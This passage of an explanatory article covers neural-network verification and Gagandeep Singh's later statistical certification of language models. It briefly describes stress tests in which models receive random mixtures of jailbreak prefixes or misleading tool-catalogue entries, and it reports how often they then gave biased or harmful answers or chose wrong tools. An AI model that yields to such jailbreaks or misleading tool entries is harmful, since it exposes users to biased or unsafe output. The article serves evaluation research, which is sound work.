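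Singh and colleagues point out that two earlier verifiers, Reluplex and Fast-Lin, are unsound for this reason. In the GPUPoly paper, Müller and colleagues cite later work by Jia and Rinard (2020) and Zombori and colleagues (2021), who exploited rounding errors to defeat verifiers that did not account for them. DeepPoly and GPUPoly round outwards, as DeepZ does, and replace each coefficient in a bound with a small interval. GPUPoly also allows for every order in which the network might add its numbers. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations.

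PRIMA is only partly protected against rounding errors. Its bounds on groups of neurons go to a commercial solver, Gurobi, which ERAN's safeguards against rounding do not cover. Most of the 510 proofs on the small MNIST network rely on Gurobi. They are probably correct, since a rounding error matters only when the margin is extremely small, but they lack the full guarantee that "proof" implies.

### Where do verifiers stand now?

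The ETH experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and other tools have since taken the lead. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank seven tools, not including ERAN, on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. First place went to α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign led by Huan Zhang.

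The winner, α,β-CROWN, still has much in common with DeepPoly. It grew out of CROWN, a 2018 method whose bounds are equivalent to DeepPoly's, and it too substitutes linear bounds back through the network. Unlike DeepPoly, which chooses each lower line by a fixed rule, α,β-CROWN adjusts its lines to get the tightest final result. If the proof still fails, it splits neurons into positive and negative cases, as in the two-pixel example, and works through many cases on a graphics processor. Several of the other tools use zonotopes, the sets behind DeepZ.

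The problems are more varied than those in the ETH papers. They include classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (which have 100 and 200 kinds of object, compared with ten in CIFAR10) and networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Size is still an obstacle. The team behind NNV, which came fifth, added a statistical method for larger networks and inputs, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

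Rounding is still a concern. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say that their tool accounts for it, but the contest has no direct way to check whether a proof is valid. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a working counterexample. A false proof therefore earns full points unless another tool finds a counterexample.

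## How did Gagandeep Singh carry the work on at Illinois?

Singh continued the ETH work at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), which is also home to the team behind α,β-CROWN. He completed his doctorate in September 2020, and the earliest Illinois course on his Grainger College of Engineering profile is from autumn 2021. He was also an affiliated researcher at VMware Research, part of a software company. Two papers with Püschel, GPUPoly and PRIMA, came out after his doctorate. GPUPoly appeared in 2021, and the programming languages conference POPL accepted PRIMA that September. None of his group's papers on language models discussed below has a co-author from ETH.

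At UIUC, Singh leads the FOCAL (Formally Certified Automation and Learning) Lab. He says on his web page that he wants "theoretically principled approaches (as opposed to 'IT WORKS')". He taught a course on "Trustworthy AI Systems" every autumn from 2022 to 2025.

### What does Singh say is wrong with testing?

Singh's first statements of the case at UIUC stay close to the ETH papers. A lack of trust is holding networks back in driving, medical diagnosis and finance, according to Singh (2022), in *Formal Methods and Deep Learning*, the abstract of a tutorial. A year later the emphasis was on generalization, meaning how well a network copes with inputs outside its test set. Measuring a network on a finite test set "cannot ensure DNN safety on inputs in the wild", wrote Singh (2023), in *Trust and Safety with Certified AI*, the abstract of a talk at a machine learning workshop. (DNN stands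 for deep neural network.)

This version needs no attacker, so it avoids much of the criticism by Gilmer and colleagues, but it requires more of a certificate. A photograph of a new road is almost never within ε of a picture in the test set, so proofs of local robustness don't cover it. Singh, Laurel and colleagues partly concede this in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (2025), a monograph that gives the fullest account of Singh's views. The group, which includes Huan Zhang of the α,β-CROWN team, calls local properties "not ideal" and would prefer global ones, which don't depend on a particular test input. However, global properties are hard to write down for pictures and text, because a single pixel has no clear meaning.

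The monograph describes how a developer should build and release a network:

1. The developer collects representative data and trains the network to be as accurate as possible on test inputs of the same kind.
2. An expert in the application writes specifications. Each one consists of a set of inputs, possibly infinite, and a condition that the outputs must meet.
3. The expert checks the network against the specifications. The standard may be that it satisfies a large fraction of them, since few networks satisfy all.
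4. If the network falls short, the developer repairs it, for example with further training, and the expert checks it again. If it passes, it goes into use.
5. While it is in use, a monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. The experts write new specifications for these, and the network goes back for repair or retraining.

Ordinary testing measures accuracy in step 1. Developers usually use it in step 3 as well, trying a finite number of inputs from each specification. Singh and his co-authors want to use a verifier in step 3 instead. They claim that a network which satisfies more specifications is less likely to misbehave, but not that a network which passes is safe. Whether the claim is true depends on how well the expert in step 2 foresaw what could go wrong.

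### What did the group add to verification?

Some properties involve several runs of a network. One example is fairness, where changing a person's gender or race should not much affect the output. Another is resistance to a universal perturbation, a single change that makes the network misclassify many different pictures. Suppose the same amount d, between −0.1 and 0.1, is added to every pixel's brightness. If the network misclassifies picture A only when d is above 0.05, and picture B only when d is below −0.05, it is not robust on either picture, but no single value of d makes it misclassify both. A verifier that examines A and B separately misses this, so the group developed methods that track the change the two runs share.

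A repaired network needs a new proof, because a proof about the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones. Starting again after every repair takes a lot of computation, and Singh lists papers on transferring proofs, sharing them and verifying networks incrementally, as well as a US National Science Foundation grant for this work. In the two-pixel example, if splitting two neurons into positive and negative cases completed the proof for the original network, the verifier could start with the same four cases on the repaired one. It would still have to check each case, but it wouldn't have to search for a useful split.

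The group also trains networks to be easier to certify, as DiffAI did at ETH. Suppose a verifier can prove only that the score for 7 minus the score for 2 is at least −0.5. The training procedure calculates how each weight affects that bound and adjusts the weights to raise it. Singh and colleagues explain that this is hard to do well because an imprecise verifier constrains the network too much and reduces its accuracy, while a precise one makes the training problem too complicated to solve. The group's additions include training against rotations and similar changes, and against universal perturbations.

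The group studied which features of a picture a robustness proof relies on. For networks trained in the standard way, the proofs relied on features that make no sense to a person. Certified training removed those features but also some meaningful ones. The monograph concludes that a network can satisfy a safety property and still be untrustworthy.

ConstraintFlow, which the group released in March 2024, deals with errors in the verifier itself. According to Avaljot Singh, one of its developers and a doctoral student of Gagandeep Singh, it is a small programming language for writing verifiers like DeepPoly, and it can automatically check that their rules are sound. DeepPoly's upper line for a ReLU whose input lies between −2 and 2 is 0.5x + 1. If a programmer left out the 1, the line would give 1 at x = 2, where the ReLU outputs 2, and the verifier could then certify false properties. An automatic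 check would catch this before anybody ran the verifier on a network. That helps with the problem at VNN-COMP, where a false proof can go unnoticed, although correct rules don't guarantee that the code running them is correct.

### Why did the certificates become statistical?

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes a text called a prompt and produces an answer in small pieces called tokens. The ETH methods don't work well on these models. They need the weights, which many companies keep secret, and the ranges they compute become too wide to be useful on very large networks. Prompts also have no obvious equivalent of ε.

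Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* that any language model will produce a harmful answer in some conversation if the set of possible conversations is large enough. The answer to "is it always safe?" would then be no for every model, which would not help anyone choose between them. The group therefore estimates how *often* a model fails.

### A bias certificate, step by step

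The method is easiest to follow in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, a paper on social bias by Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025). They start with a pair of prompts that differ only in gender, for example two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. They then put the same randomly generated text in front of both prompts. In the hardest case, this prefix mixes instructions from known jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

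The specification has three parts: a distribution Δ from which to draw prompt pairs, the model L, and a program D that compares the two answers and returns 0 if it finds no bias. The quantity to certify is

C = Pr[D(L(P₁), L(P₂)) = 0], with the pair P₁, P₂ drawn at random from Δ.

Chaudhary and colleagues draw 50 prefixes, give the model each pair, and count how often it passes, meaning that D returns 0. They convert the count into a confidence interval with the 1934 Clopper–Pearson method. If the model passes 40 times out of 50, the 95% interval is roughly 0.66 to 0.90. The lower limit is the pass rate at which 40 or more passes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 40 or fewer would. Each certificate takes a minute or two.

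They repeated this for 250 sentences and averaged the limits. The table shows five of the nine models they tested, all since superseded.

| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, one fixed jailbreak | Certified range, random jailbreak mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
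| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

The GPT-4 results are the best argument for the method. The model looked almost perfect with no prefix and with the fixed jailbreak, but showed more bias when the jailbreak varied. However, this difference was found mainly by varying the prompts, and a tester who did that without calculating an interval would also have noticed it.

Claude's range is about as good as 50 samples allow. A model that passes all 50 gets a range of 93% to 100%, which is consistent with both a model that never fails and one that fails once in 30. Raising the lower limit to 99% would take about 370 samples without a failure, and raising it to 99.99% would take about 37,000.

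The result also depends on D, which matched human judges' verdicts in 76% of cases. The certificate therefore bounds how often D finds no bias. A refusal to answer usually counts as a pass. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper by other researchers on certifying models with imperfect judges, warns against confusing statistical validity with "objective moral correctness".

Unlike DeepPoly's guarantee, which holds with certainty for every picture in its region, the bias certificate covers an average over prompts from Δ, and the procedure may produce a wrong range up to 5% of the time. With 250 certificates, as many as a dozen could be wrong. If users write prompts unlike those in Δ, the range may not apply to them.

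### Knowledge, conversations, agents and driving

The group has since used the same approach for other properties. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, list earlier certificates for reading comprehension in general knowledge and medicine. Lumos is a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, and in one experiment the researchers used it to test a model on driving again. They gave pictures of driving scenes to Qwen-VL, which takes both images and text, and certified that at least 90% of its responses were incorrect and unsafe for right turns in the rain. This test is much closer to a real hazard than slightly brightening a photograph of a car, though the model was only answering questions and wasn't steering a vehicle.

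To test for harmful conversations, Wang and colleagues link questions with similar meanings into a graph and draw random sequences of questions from it. A conversation counts as a failure if a judge program finds any answer harmful. For the worst model, they certified a failure rate of at least 70% under one of their distributions. They found Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier the safest, though three of the six authors work at Amazon, which makes Nova.

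They contrast their method with a benchmark of 20 conversations, which can reveal at most 20 failures. With 100 questions, there are up to 10 billion possible five-turn sequences, and they write that a certified failure rate of 40% would mean at least 40% of these can cause harm. This follows only if every sequence is equally likely. Some of their distributions favour certain sequences, so a 40% failure rate could come from a much smaller share of the possible sequences.

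Software agents, which are language models that use other programs as tools, also did badly. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, added misleading entries to a catalogue of tools and ran 1,000 trials of ten rounds each. In the two hardest settings, the agents chose suitable tools in every round in at most about 20% of trials. One bad choice fails a whole trial, so even an agent that was right 85% of the time in each round, independently, would pass only about 20% of trials. The trials were also a stress test, because the misleading entries changed in response to the agent's previous choice.

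### Is this proof or careful testing?

The obvious objection is that Singh's group now certifies from samples, which the ETH papers said was not enough. A test on 10,000 random pictures from the region around the handwritten 7 would produce the same type of certificate. The objection also appears in the group's own work. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), with Singh as last author, write that estimates from samples "offer no sound guarantees". *Noisy but Valid* cautions against relying too much on statistical certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

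The group argues that a benchmark score applies only to the prompts in the benchmark, while a random sample supports a conclusion about the whole distribution. In the Lumos paper, Chaudhary and colleagues add that individual failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts, and that black-box statistical certification gives "the strongest attainable guarantees" for real-world use. Amazon Science's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes the work on conversations as a move from "empirical spot-checking to statistical certification".

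This is a fair reply to people who rely on fixed benchmarks, but the certificate is still not a proof about the model's worst behaviour. The bias paper states plainly that its specifications concern average behaviour. The public descriptions are not always so clear. In *Formal Methods for the Era of LLMs*, the abstract of a talk in Hong Kong, Singh writes that the methods "statistically certify" safety properties. In *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, the abstract of a keynote that June, Singh (2026) writes only "certify" in the corresponding line.

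BEAVER partly addresses the objection. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, so anyone with access to these numbers can calculate the probability of a whole answer. BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers to one prompt, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a program checks whether each finished answer is acceptable. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the unacceptable ones 0.12, the chance of an acceptable answer must lie between 0.70 and 0.88. As with DeepPoly, the range certainly contains the true value, and more computation narrows it.

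Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER certified that a prompt was risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling method with the same budget. But each range covers only one prompt, so they sampled again to draw conclusions about many prompts. They reported with 95% confidence that, for every model and task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky. Long answers are also likely to be difficult for BEAVER, because their probability is spread over many wordings.

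Some people who favour formal methods doubt that researchers should apply them to the network itself. The LessWrong forum post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls that approach "a nonstarter", because proofs that were already demanding for toy language models would be impractical for real ones. BEAVER avoids this problem by running the model instead of analysing its weights, so it can show how likely an answer is but cannot cover a whole region of inputs as DeepPoly does.

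### Has Singh taken a position on AI policy?

Singh has said more about how companies evaluate their models than about what governments should require. In *Keeping chatbots free of biases*, a university news story by Adams (2024), he says the industry relies on "a small set of benchmark inputs", and that good results on them don't guarantee ethical output in situations the tests left out. He presents the bias certificates as a way for developers to decide whether a model is suitable for release.

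He also co-leads a working group on science and technology at the University of Illinois's Institute of Government and Public Affairs. The group focuses on AI governance and the future of work. His lab has received a research grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The BEAVER paper comes closest to a policy proposal, suggesting that a model's published description could include a certified rate of risky prompts, which others could recompute and confirm. Singh is not known to have supported a particular law or said that regulators should make certificates compulsory.
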